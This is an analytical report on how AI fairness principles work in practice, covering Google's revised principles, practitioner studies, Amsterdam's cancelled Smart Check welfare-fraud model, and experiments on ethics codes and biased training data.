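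In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which worked with designers and engineers to apply the principles to products. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules.

### Google's 2018 objective and its 2025 revision

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested over Project Maven. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them "concrete standards" that would govern research and product development. In February 2025 the company replaced its seven objectives with three broad headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

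Most public criticism concerned Google's decision to drop its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. But Google also changed the text on unfair bias a great deal.

| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Second of seven objectives, with its own paragraph | End of one item under the second of three headings |
| Commitment | "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias" | "avoid unfair bias" |
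| Effects on people | "seek to avoid unjust impacts on people" | "mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes" |
| Characteristics named | Race, ethnicity, gender, nationality, income, sexual orientation, ability, political or religious belief | None |
| Difficulty of the concept | Telling fair from unfair bias "is not always simple" and differs across cultures | Not mentioned |
| Methods | None in this objective | "rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards" |
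| Measure or threshold | None | None |

Removing the named characteristics probably matters most to developers. The 2018 list included income, which discrimination law often doesn't cover, so a developer who wanted to test whether a product worked worse for poor people could cite the company's own principles. Under the 2025 version, she would have to persuade her colleagues that such a difference counts as unfair bias.

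The word "reinforcing" also covered systems that pass on an inequality they did not create, as Facebook's software did when it learned from men's and women's past clicks on job adverts. A developer could still read "avoid unfair bias" to include these systems, but a colleague could more easily reply that the bias was already in the data.

The new wording is better in one respect, because it connects unfair bias with testing and monitoring, which the 2018 objective did not mention. A developer can cite it to ask for checks after release. But neither version would help her choose between equal selection rates and equal error rates for a hiring tool, so the 2018 text was less concrete than the phrase "concrete standards" suggests. Google also has internal policies and reviews, so the shorter public text is not evidence that its teams now test less.

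### What practitioners report

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of how people in industry work on responsible AI, which includes privacy, safety and transparency as well as fairness. The studies appeared between 2019 and August 2025, and most relied on interviews.

They found clear signs of progress. In the earlier studies, many developers had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work, but more recent participants usually had. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that the people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Fairness testing used to depend on a volunteer or a public scandal, but many participants in studies since 2023 described established procedures for it. More of them used free software toolkits that calculate fairness measures.

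However, more than 120 of the 161 papers reported that practitioners, including those responsible for this work, lacked the necessary knowledge or training. For example, several studies found that people who wanted to use a fairness toolkit did not understand the difference between disparate impact, which compares how often a tool selects people from each group, and equal opportunity, which compares how often it selects the qualified people in each group.

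Some practitioners misused the toolkits as a result. In one study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting or ignoring the column that recorded people's sex. This rarely solves the problem, because proxies for sex, such as part-time work, remain in the data. If a team deletes the column from its test data too, it can no longer compare the results for men and women.

In another study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Since the main measures conflict, a biased model may well pass at least one. A developer who picks measures this way may not be dishonest, because she may see that the model passed several and assume it has done well.

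More than 120 papers also reported that companies gave fairness work a low priority compared with other AI development. Practitioners described small teams, deadlines that left time only for superficial checks, and resistance from managers when a fairness problem threatened to delay a launch. Startups had particular difficulty because many were struggling to survive. More than 100 papers reported that guidance and tools were too abstract for the product or stage of work at hand.

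These counts don't measure how much each problem contributes. A paper can report several problems, and at least 80 of the 161 must have reported both a lack of knowledge and low priority. A paper counts the same whether its participants mentioned a problem in passing or called it the only cause. Only two papers used controlled experiments, so the review offers very little evidence about what would happen if a company fixed one of the problems.

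The sample is also limited in that only nine papers included participants from Asia and few looked specifically at generative AI. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, and two of those five helped to write its fairness checklist. All nine had published studies that qualified for the review. They therefore know the field unusually well, but they are partly assessing their own employer and their own research. Their conclusions are not especially flattering to industry, so bias in its favour is less of a worry.

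In a smaller study, *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries. They didn't mention fairness in their recruitment messages, so they were less likely to attract only people who already cared about it, which is a common problem in this research.

The results were much worse than the recent trend in the larger review. Twelve of the 26 described little or no evaluation of fairness, and 11 relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy. Only three used measures that compare groups or individuals. One participant initially thought that a model with accuracy above 80% was fair. If a dataset included few enough women, such a model could be right about nearly all the men and wrong about most of the women.

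The interviewers asked participants how they balanced fairness against performance, usability and deadlines. Sixteen participants left fairness out of the decision, and only four treated it as a core value. One participant called it "a cherry on top of the cake".

Some of these people worked on products such as remote sensing or wireless communication, where it may be less obvious who could suffer discrimination. The interviewers also explained fairness to participants who didn't know the term, which may have influenced their later answers. So the study can't show what share of developers neglect fairness, but it suggests that research on volunteers interested in the subject gives too favourable a picture.

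### Abstraction, time and authority

Vague principles cause some of the difficulty. A participant in the checklist study said that people want to do the right thing but "don't know what the right thing is". Looking elsewhere for a definition may not help much. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) reviewed 65 blog posts, reports and other non-academic documents and found that they defined fairness requirements in various ways. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral thesis based on interviews with nine practitioners, also found that individual teams or companies settle on their own definitions.

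But abstraction is probably not the main obstacle. Only four of the 26 practitioners Boufaied and colleagues interviewed named unclear definitions or measures as a challenge in applying fairness, while 12 named problems with data, such as having too few people from some groups. Just one named a lack of time, but that figure is misleading. Many of the interviewees put deadlines or performance ahead of fairness when asked about trade-offs, and people who never planned to test for fairness are unlikely to complain that they had no time for it.

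Finance, health care and human resources are a useful comparison because laws on discrimination or privacy already apply there. Deng and colleagues found only a few studies of these fields, but the results were consistent. Companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or people with the right expertise, so the testing remained improvised.

Abstraction and low priority also make each other worse. A product manager can see when a team has missed a deadline, but no one can show that it has failed to "be fair". A data science manager told Boufaied and colleagues that "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement, it would be deprioritized". If a written requirement said that the gap between qualified men and women must stay below 5 points, a developer could show that the product had failed to meet it. The requirement wouldn't itself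 give her more time, but she would have a much stronger case for requesting it.

It would still matter who could act on the failure. Participants in the checklist study compared fairness with accessibility, or making software usable by disabled people. One recalled that teams used to release products despite accessibility problems, but "now they definitely block shipping". Under the company's accessibility checklist, it did not matter if only one person had asked for a review.

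Accessibility also has unusually definite tests. For example, the most widely used web standard requires normal text to have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background. This makes it hard to tell whether the clear tests or the power to stop a release made the difference. A company could give its fairness reviewers the same power relatively quickly. Giving them an equally clear test would be harder, because the company would first have to choose one of the conflicting measures of fairness and defend that choice to the people it disadvantages.

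## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

The city of Amsterdam chose a fairness measure, repeatedly tested a model against it and stopped the project when the results were bad, which many practitioners in the company studies could not do. The model, Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), was meant to pick out which welfare applications to investigate. The city followed most of the usual advice on responsible AI, but when the model went live in 2023, it still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

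Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. Their account is in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the calculations are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The city could not reproduce some of its earlier figures exactly, but the journalists found that the discrepancies made no substantive difference.

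### Why the city wanted a model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. The applicant may have to wait longer for money. According to Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

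The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those it investigated, and screen with less bias than its caseworkers did. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, because people who receive too much welfare may have to pay it back.

Officials knew how badly such a project could go. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the national government used an algorithm to create risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

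### The model and what it learned from

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that largely adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information, so an official can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 pieces of information, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

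The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for people who build the city's models, warns that the remaining variables can still act as proxies. For example, if migrants had moved house more often than other applicants, an applicant's number of addresses would have partly revealed whether they were a migrant.

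The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, in which city employees had judged whether each case was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to apply it to migrants, the model would have learned to do the same.

The past cases were also unrepresentative. Employees had labelled more than half of them worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model can look much better on such data than it will in use. Suppose it flags 80% of the applications that need investigating and 20% of those that don't. Among 1,000 training cases, half of which need investigating, it flags 400 people correctly and 100 wrongly. Among 1,000 real applications, of which 70 need investigating, it flags 56 people correctly and 186 wrongly.

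### Which wrongful flags to count

The city thought the main harm was being investigated without good reason, so it wanted to compare wrongful flags across groups. But there are several ways to do this, and they gave different results for the first version of Smart Check.

| Measure | What it compares | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
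| False discovery rate | Share of flagged people whom it flags wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group whom it flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share of people needing no investigation whom it flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the false discovery rate, the model was biased against Dutch applicants. By the other three measures, it was biased against non-Dutch applicants.

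The city chose the false positive share, which spreads the burden of wrongful investigation evenly across whole groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure gave too much weight to the efficiency of the predictions and too little to the effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because officials need to check only the flagged applications. For the false positive rate, they would also have to find out how many unflagged applications were in order.

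This choice was reasonable, but it protects some innocent people less than others. The percentages in the table imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data, and 60% of the non-Dutch, counted as needing investigation. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, and so passed the city's test. Among applicants who needed no investigation, it would then have flagged 28% of the Dutch and 37% of the non-Dutch, so a non-Dutch applicant could fairly say that the model was still biased.

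### Reweighting the training data

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

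The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction: they were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports concluded that, overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct this, so they reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others when the model learns. In a simplified example, caseworkers had labelled 200 of 500 past cases involving people with a Western nationality as worth investigating, and 300 of 500 involving people with a non-Western one.

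1. If the label had nothing to do with nationality, each group would have 250 investigation-worthy cases and 250 others.
2. The 200 investigation-worthy Western cases therefore each get a weight of 250/200, or 1.25, and the 300 non-Western ones a weight of 250/300, or 0.83.
3. The weights for the remaining cases go the other way, with 0.83 for each of the 300 Western cases and 1.25 for each of the 200 non-Western ones.
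4. The team trains the model again on the weighted cases. Half of each group now counts as investigation-worthy, so the model gains less from items that mainly reveal nationality.

After the city changed its weights in these directions, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags, so the correction worked by the city's chosen measure. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed scrutiny.

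But the city had corrected only for nationality, so the bias against men remained. The gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and other applicants widened, as did the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The first model had already been wrong more often when it flagged a Dutch person, and evening out the wrongful flags made this worse. Lighthouse Reports compares the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing one bias always increases another. A more accurate model could avoid this trade-off, but reweighting alone adds no information that would improve accuracy.

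### The live pilot

The city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The bias returned, mostly in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had not examined in its own bias analysis.

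The model also failed at its main purpose, which was to reduce the number of investigations. It led to more of them, and they were hardly any more likely to find a real problem than the ones caseworkers had started. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which is unsurprising given that over half the cases in the training data were investigation-worthy. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it is much less clear what would have fixed the bias.

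The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. According to its summary of the final evaluation, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on performance. Lighthouse Reports' account seems more reliable because it published its data and code, but the city had no direct comparison because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

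The accounts may disagree less about bias than they appear to. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher risk for women would mean that it wrongly flagged 18.3% of them, a difference of 3.3 percentage points. With so few people, the margin of error would be about 3.6 points in either direction, so the true difference could be zero or as much as 7 points. Such a result is worrying, but it does not prove that the model would have kept wrongly flagging women more often.

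Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, recalls that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and refine it. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". In April 2024, the council agreed to end the project. By the city's rough estimate, it had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

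Groot Wassink's decision seems right. People who apply for welfare can't choose another provider, and another year of testing on live applications would have exposed more of them to wrongful investigations when the model had not yet shown a clear benefit.

### What clearer principles could have fixed

A more specific fairness principle would have helped with some of these problems. It could have listed the groups to test, with parents an obvious choice because the Fraud Scorecard had treated parenthood as a risk factor. If the principle had also required a written limit on the acceptable gap, de Koning and Groot Wassink would have had less room to disagree about the results. A precise definition of "investigation-worthy" would have made new labels more consistent, though it could not have corrected the old ones.

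All 3,400 training cases involved people the city had already investigated, so the model learned nothing about people nobody had suspected. Better wording could not have supplied the missing data. The usual remedy is to investigate a random sample of applicants, but that means investigating people without any reason for suspicion, which is the harm the city was trying to reduce.

The people who applied in 2023 also may not have resembled those who applied in 2021. The new weights reduced a gap in older data, and they could overcorrect if the mix of applicants or their circumstances changed. How much this contributed to the reversal is unclear, because the small numbers in the pilot could also explain part of it. A principle could require the city to keep testing, as it did, but following that principle would not ensure that weights chosen using older data worked for new applicants.

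Hans de Zwart, a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences who advised the city, pointed out that the reweighted model might still discriminate against migrant women, or those in certain postcodes. A principle could require tests for every such combination, but the groups would soon be too small to test. If one in ten of the pilot's applicants had been a woman with a non-Western nationality, there would have been 160 of them. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of these women, the city would have had only 24 wrongful flags to analyse, and almost none in each postcode.

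### Objections to having the system at all

Some of the people Smart Check would have scored did not want it, even in a fairer version. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest-group representatives, first heard about the plan in late 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, recalls that "everyone was against it".

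In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It objected that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. It also argued that processing everyone's personal data to find fraud was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city removed age and other variables that might discriminate and took more care over personal data, as the Participation Council had advised, but it rejected the council's advice not to build the model. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved the project. Elected city councillors had even less influence than the Participation Council, because they learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot.

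De Koning doubts that the Participation Council would ever have agreed. He thinks there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system, and that its members feared another scandal. But their emotions don't affect the merit of their argument about proportionality. The city had a better reply in its own documents. Smart Check was meant to find mistakes as well as fraud, and an applicant whose mistake goes unnoticed may later have to repay money she has already spent. Fairness measures can't settle whether preventing such debts justifies scoring every applicant, because that is a question about the system's purpose.

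De Zwart agreed with the Participation Council. He thought the city had used every tool that experts on responsible AI recommend, but that judging people by data on past behaviour was still "fundamentally a bad idea". In November 2023 he recommended that the city stop using the model, arguing that it could automate unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify this risk.

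Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds the cancellation hard to accept because the city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Van der Vliet responded that her group had always said the existing system was discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with burdensome paperwork, officials' distrust of applicants, and benefits that lag behind the cost of living.

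Berkers and Chen are right that stopping the model did not make the process fair. But the pilot had not shown that Smart Check was fairer than the caseworkers, so their argument supports correcting the caseworkers' bias, which the city could do without a model.

### Since the cancellation

The city has made some attempt to do this. In a 2024 draft letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias because every human being has it. He announced a pilot in which staff would add random checks to those they start because of a suspicion, in the hope of seeing whether bias plays a role. For example, if investigators found problems in 10% of the random checks on women but only 5% of the checks on women prompted by suspicion, their suspicions about women would be worse than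 chance.

The letter also lists some weaker safeguards. The city doesn't ask welfare applicants about their religion or origin, but this doesn't remove bias, just as leaving nationality out of Smart Check didn't, and it makes bias harder to measure. Complaints are also a weak safeguard, because applicants who can't see how caseworkers treat other people are unlikely to notice a pattern. The city received 301 complaints between 2021 and 2023 about how welfare staff had treated people, but only four complaints since 2020 had mentioned discrimination in the recorded subject.

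A similar pattern came to light nationally in October 2026. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that an internal analysis at the Dutch benefits agency UWV found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had held the analysis since December. Hans Vijlbrief, the social affairs minister, called for a thorough investigation and insisted that a surname must play no role in a fine.

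The Dutch debate about risk models has not settled either. In February 2026 the NPD, a network of Dutch public service agencies, called automated risk selection "essential" for the agencies' work but said it required care (*Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, 2026). In June, Amnesty International demanded a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and urged agencies to stop using them immediately (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

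Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher whose work Amsterdam drew on for its handbook, finds it hard to say whether governments should stop using such algorithms. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview with the university newspaper Cursor, she says it is almost impossible to completely prevent discrimination by algorithms, partly because people can only really establish it after it has happened. She suggests governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place.

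De Zwart would rather the city built an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model could also be biased, for example by overlooking eligible migrants more often than other residents. But the people it wrongly flagged might receive an unnecessary letter, which is much less harmful than an unnecessary home visit.

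## Two experiments on codes, reminders and guidance for developers

Amsterdam built only one Smart Check, so nobody can tell how it would have turned out if its designers had used a clearer principle. Experiments are better suited to this kind of question because researchers can give randomly chosen developers a code of ethics, a reminder about bias or technical advice, and compare their work with that of developers who got nothing. Such experiments are rare in research on responsible AI, but two, from 2018 and 2020, tested measures that organisations commonly try.

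In the first experiment, reading a professional code made no detectable difference to developers' decisions, though the study could have missed a modest effect. In the second, a reminder about bias made engineers' algorithms more accurate but not noticeably less biased, and better data helped most.

### Testing the ACM code

The ACM intends its code of ethics, which includes the instruction to be fair and not discriminate, as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill knew of no test of whether it serves that purpose, so they ran one, reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018).

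They first asked software researchers about ethical decisions they had faced, but concluded that people might not remember such decisions or want to discuss them face to face. They then turned to a forum where programmers ask each other for advice, and sorted 82 posts about ethics into six topics, such as collecting user data and reporting problems. They wrote 21 short scenarios, or vignettes, based on these posts and earlier research. They tested the scenarios on nine graduate students and kept 11, preferring those the students had disagreed on, because people don't need a code to make an easy decision.

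The participants were 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professionals with at least five years' experience. Each imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that strong ethical standards were the backbone. Participants then read vignettes and, for each one, chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. In one, a developer could either download the company's code to a personal hard drive to continue working at home or stay late at the office.

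The two halves did not differ significantly on any vignette, among either students or professionals. Excluding the two students who neither opened the code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the background page did not change the result. Hagendorff, who compared 22 AI guidelines, called the results "disillusioning".

### How large an effect the study could have missed

A result that isn't significant can mean that the code has no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, a difference on a vignette had to be about 27 percentage points, such as 64% against 37% choosing the same action, for the study to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. For the students, the figure is about 35 points. If reading the code had changed the answers of one professional in ten, the study would have had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting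 the effect.

Those figures apply to a single test. The researchers ran 11 tests for each group, which gives a roughly 40% chance that at least one will look significant by luck, so they applied a stricter standard. Under that standard, if the code had affected only one vignette, the study could have reliably detected a difference among professionals only if it was about 35 points or more.

The published counts include some fairly large gaps. The table gives the percentage of each group that chose the first of the two actions.

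| Vignette | Students, code / no code | Professionals, code / no code |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility to report | 79 / 68 | 71 / 59 |
| User data collection | 28 / 44 | 31 / 39 |
| Intellectual property | 45 / 47 | 71 / 50 |
| Taking code home | 0 / 3 | 10 / 11 |
| Code quality | 66 / 68 | 65 / 54 |
| Honesty to a customer | 41 / 38 | 51 / 48 |
| Managing staff and time | 17 / 9 | 22 / 29 |
| Software that cheats an emissions test | 17 / 21 | 43 / 38 |

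On user data, the two groups of students differed by 16 points. The margin of error is about 23 points either way, so the code could have had a very large effect or none. The two groups of professionals differed in the same direction, but by only 9 points.

The biggest gap is in the professionals' answers on intellectual property. Taken alone, it would pass the usual test, since a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But it failed the stricter test, and the students show no such gap, so chance is a reasonable explanation. Hardly any students in either group would have taken the code home, so the ACM Code of Ethics had almost no room to make a difference among them.

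So the experiment makes it unlikely that reading the code greatly changes developers' decisions, but it doesn't rule out a modest improvement. That might still be worth having, since giving developers a code costs very little.

The comparison also made any effect of the code harder to detect, because the group without the code had just read that their company cared about ethics. McNamara and colleagues therefore tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a one-line commitment. They could not test the effect of a company training people in its code and punishing violations, because the employer was imaginary. They also measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would do with a deadline and a manager waiting.

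The study provides even less evidence about fairness. None of the seven vignettes written for software concerns discrimination. The other four draw on an earlier study of business students. One of these resembles the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and the article does not describe the other three. The ACM's clause on discrimination could therefore have had little or no influence on the answers.

### Codes in other fields

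The earlier study, Cleek and Leonard's *Can corporate codes of ethics influence behavior?* (1998), surveyed 150 business students using seven scenarios and also found that company codes had no influence. But McNamara and colleagues cite six studies outside software in which people making simulated decisions made fewer unethical choices when there was a code. They cite only two, including Cleek and Leonard's, that found no significant effect.

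The effect of a code may depend on who issues it. *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context*, a study of 613 US management accountants, found that they saw less wrongdoing in organisations with a company code, while professional codes made no difference. Neither kind made them more likely to report wrongdoing. Companies with codes also put more weight on social responsibility, so the code may reflect a better culture rather than cause one. This would fit the meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites, which pointed to the importance of culture.

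### Students who remembered the Volkswagen scandal

Volkswagen had programmed some diesel cars to detect an official inspection and reduce their emissions until it was over. In one vignette, participants could choose to write similar software. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had recognised any news stories, and 19 of the 63 students mentioned the Volkswagen case. None of the 19 had chosen to write the cheating software. The published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students had, a difference that would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

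McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may decide better if they can connect their choices to well-known cases. This is plausible, since a case shows what a bad decision looks like at work and what happens afterward. But the researchers did not choose at random which students knew the Volkswagen story. Students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, or may simply have learned that the company got caught and had to pay about $30 billion.

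Forty-two of the 105 professionals chose to write the cheating software, including 43% of those who had seen the ACM code, but only one mentioned Volkswagen. Many of these experienced American developers had probably heard of the scandal by 2018 and either missed the connection or didn't bother to mention it. If so, mentioning the story is a poor measure of knowing it. A better test would give a random half of the developers a case to read, such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, before they build a model.

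### A programming task with four versions

The second experiment dealt with discrimination directly and measured what engineers built instead of what they said they would do. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine learning engineers to write an algorithm that predicts people's mathematics scores from the biographical details on a job application. Most were taking a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers with more experience. Each algorithm predicted scores for 20,000 people, for a total of 8.2 million predictions.

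The data came from an OECD survey of adults who had taken a standardised test, so the researchers knew everyone's real score. Employers rarely have comparable data on the people they reject.

The researchers divided the engineers at random into four groups.

| Group | Data for building the algorithm | Other help | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Biased | None | Point of comparison |
| Better data | Representative | None | Less bias and more hours of work |
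| Reminder | Biased | A non-technical warning about bias | More accurate, but mainly because predictions varied less |
| Guidance | Biased | The warning and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting the data | Less bias among those who understood it, but worse overall than the reminder alone |

According to the public plan for the experiment, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's *Biased Programmers?* (2019), the biased data contained people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. In a simplified example, 50 women score 300 and 50 score 200, an average of 250. If the data include only 10 of the high scorers and 30 of the low scorers, the women in the data average 225. An algorithm that learns from these data will tend to underrate women, even if the engineer has no prejudice.

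The researchers rewarded accuracy on a representative population, with grades for the students and prizes for the freelancers, so engineers could expect to do better if they corrected the bias. Many workplaces give engineers less incentive to do this, because a fairer model may delay a launch.

### The gender audit

To check for bias, the researchers compared the predictions with people's real scores. They also tested each algorithm on pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender. If an algorithm predicted 260 for the man and 245 for the woman, the difference could come only from gender.

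The audit is a good test for direct discrimination, but it can miss the indirect kind. If an engineer deleted gender from the data, the two predictions would always match, even if proxies still led the algorithm to underrate women. A comparison with real scores would reveal this, so it helps to have both checks.

In the experiment, an algorithm counted as biased if its predictions were systematically wrong or changed with gender. The experiment did not address whether an employer should use mathematics scores to allocate jobs at all.

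### Data, reminders and guidance

Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. One-third of the benefit of better data came through the engineers' effort, because engineers with better data worked longer and responded more to the incentives. Cowgill and colleagues attribute this to the higher return on an extra hour of work when the data are good. A company that gives its developers a fairness principle but poor data may therefore also get less effort from them. The four-page summary gives no other effect sizes, so it does not show how many points women lost because of the biased data.

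The reminder is the closest of the four versions to a fairness principle, since it raised the issue without explaining what to do. It improved accuracy, but mostly by reducing variance. To see what this means, suppose four women each score 250 and an algorithm predicts 210, 230, 230 and 250. On average, it underrates them by 20 points, which is its bias. The predictions also vary around their own average of 230. The usual measure of accuracy combines the two:

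average squared error = bias² + variance = 20² + 200 = 600

If a more careful engineer gets predictions of 225, 230, 230 and 235, the variance falls to 12.5 and the average squared error to 412.5. The algorithm is more accurate, but it still underrates the women by 20 points on average. A company that looked only at accuracy would conclude that the reminder had worked.

In a footnote, *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020) describes reminders as among the most effective ways to encourage engineers to improve fairness. This seems too generous if fairness means that women should not systematically get lower predictions than they deserve. Reminders are easy to give and made the algorithms better, but in this experiment they did little to correct those low predictions.

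The technical guidance explained how to correct for missing people. In the example, an engineer could count each of the 10 high-scoring women five times and each of the 30 low-scoring women about 1.7 times, which brings the average back to 250. Engineers who understood the advice reduced bias, but most did not follow it. The group's algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder.

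Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had warned in their plan that programmers might misunderstand, ignore or misapply the techniques. The successful engineers may have been more skilled to begin with, so their results don't prove that everyone would reduce bias if they understood the advice. Still, guidance that is specific enough to use can fail because developers lack knowledge or time, and practitioners report the same problem with fairness toolkits.

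### The engineers' gender, ethnicity and implicit bias

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores for implicit bias wrote less biased code. They measured implicit bias with an implicit association test, which is meant to detect unconscious associations, in this case between gender and careers. The evidence is weaker for black and Latino engineers than for women. About 29% of the engineers were women, but only about 5% were black or Latino, or roughly 20 people spread over four versions of the task.

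Engineers of the same gender did tend to make similar errors, which gives companies a different reason to build mixed teams. Suppose each engineer's errors have a variance of 100, and a team averages two engineers' predictions. If the correlation between their errors is r, the variance of the team's errors is 50 × (1 + r). This is 90 when the correlation is 0.8 and 60 when it is 0.2. A mixed team can therefore predict better even when all its members are equally biased.

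VentureBeat covered this finding under the headline *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, which contradicts its own article. According to the article, individuals were about equally biased whatever their gender or ethnicity. A company that believed the headline might hire a few women and expect them to notice the bias, but leave its data unchanged.

### Arguments that change managers' minds

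Managers, not engineers, usually decide whether a company adopts an algorithm. In January 2020, Cowgill and colleagues tested how arguments about fairness affect these managers. They recruited about 500 US adults with management experience for each of two studies and asked them to play executives in two cases. In one, a technology company used hiring software whose recommendations for technical jobs were 71% men and 29% women. In the other, a bank's software charged Latino and African-American business owners slightly more interest than white ones.

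The cases drew on real research in which the existing process had produced larger gaps than the AI. A random third of the participants saw this comparison, a third could click to see it, and the rest got no information about the existing process.

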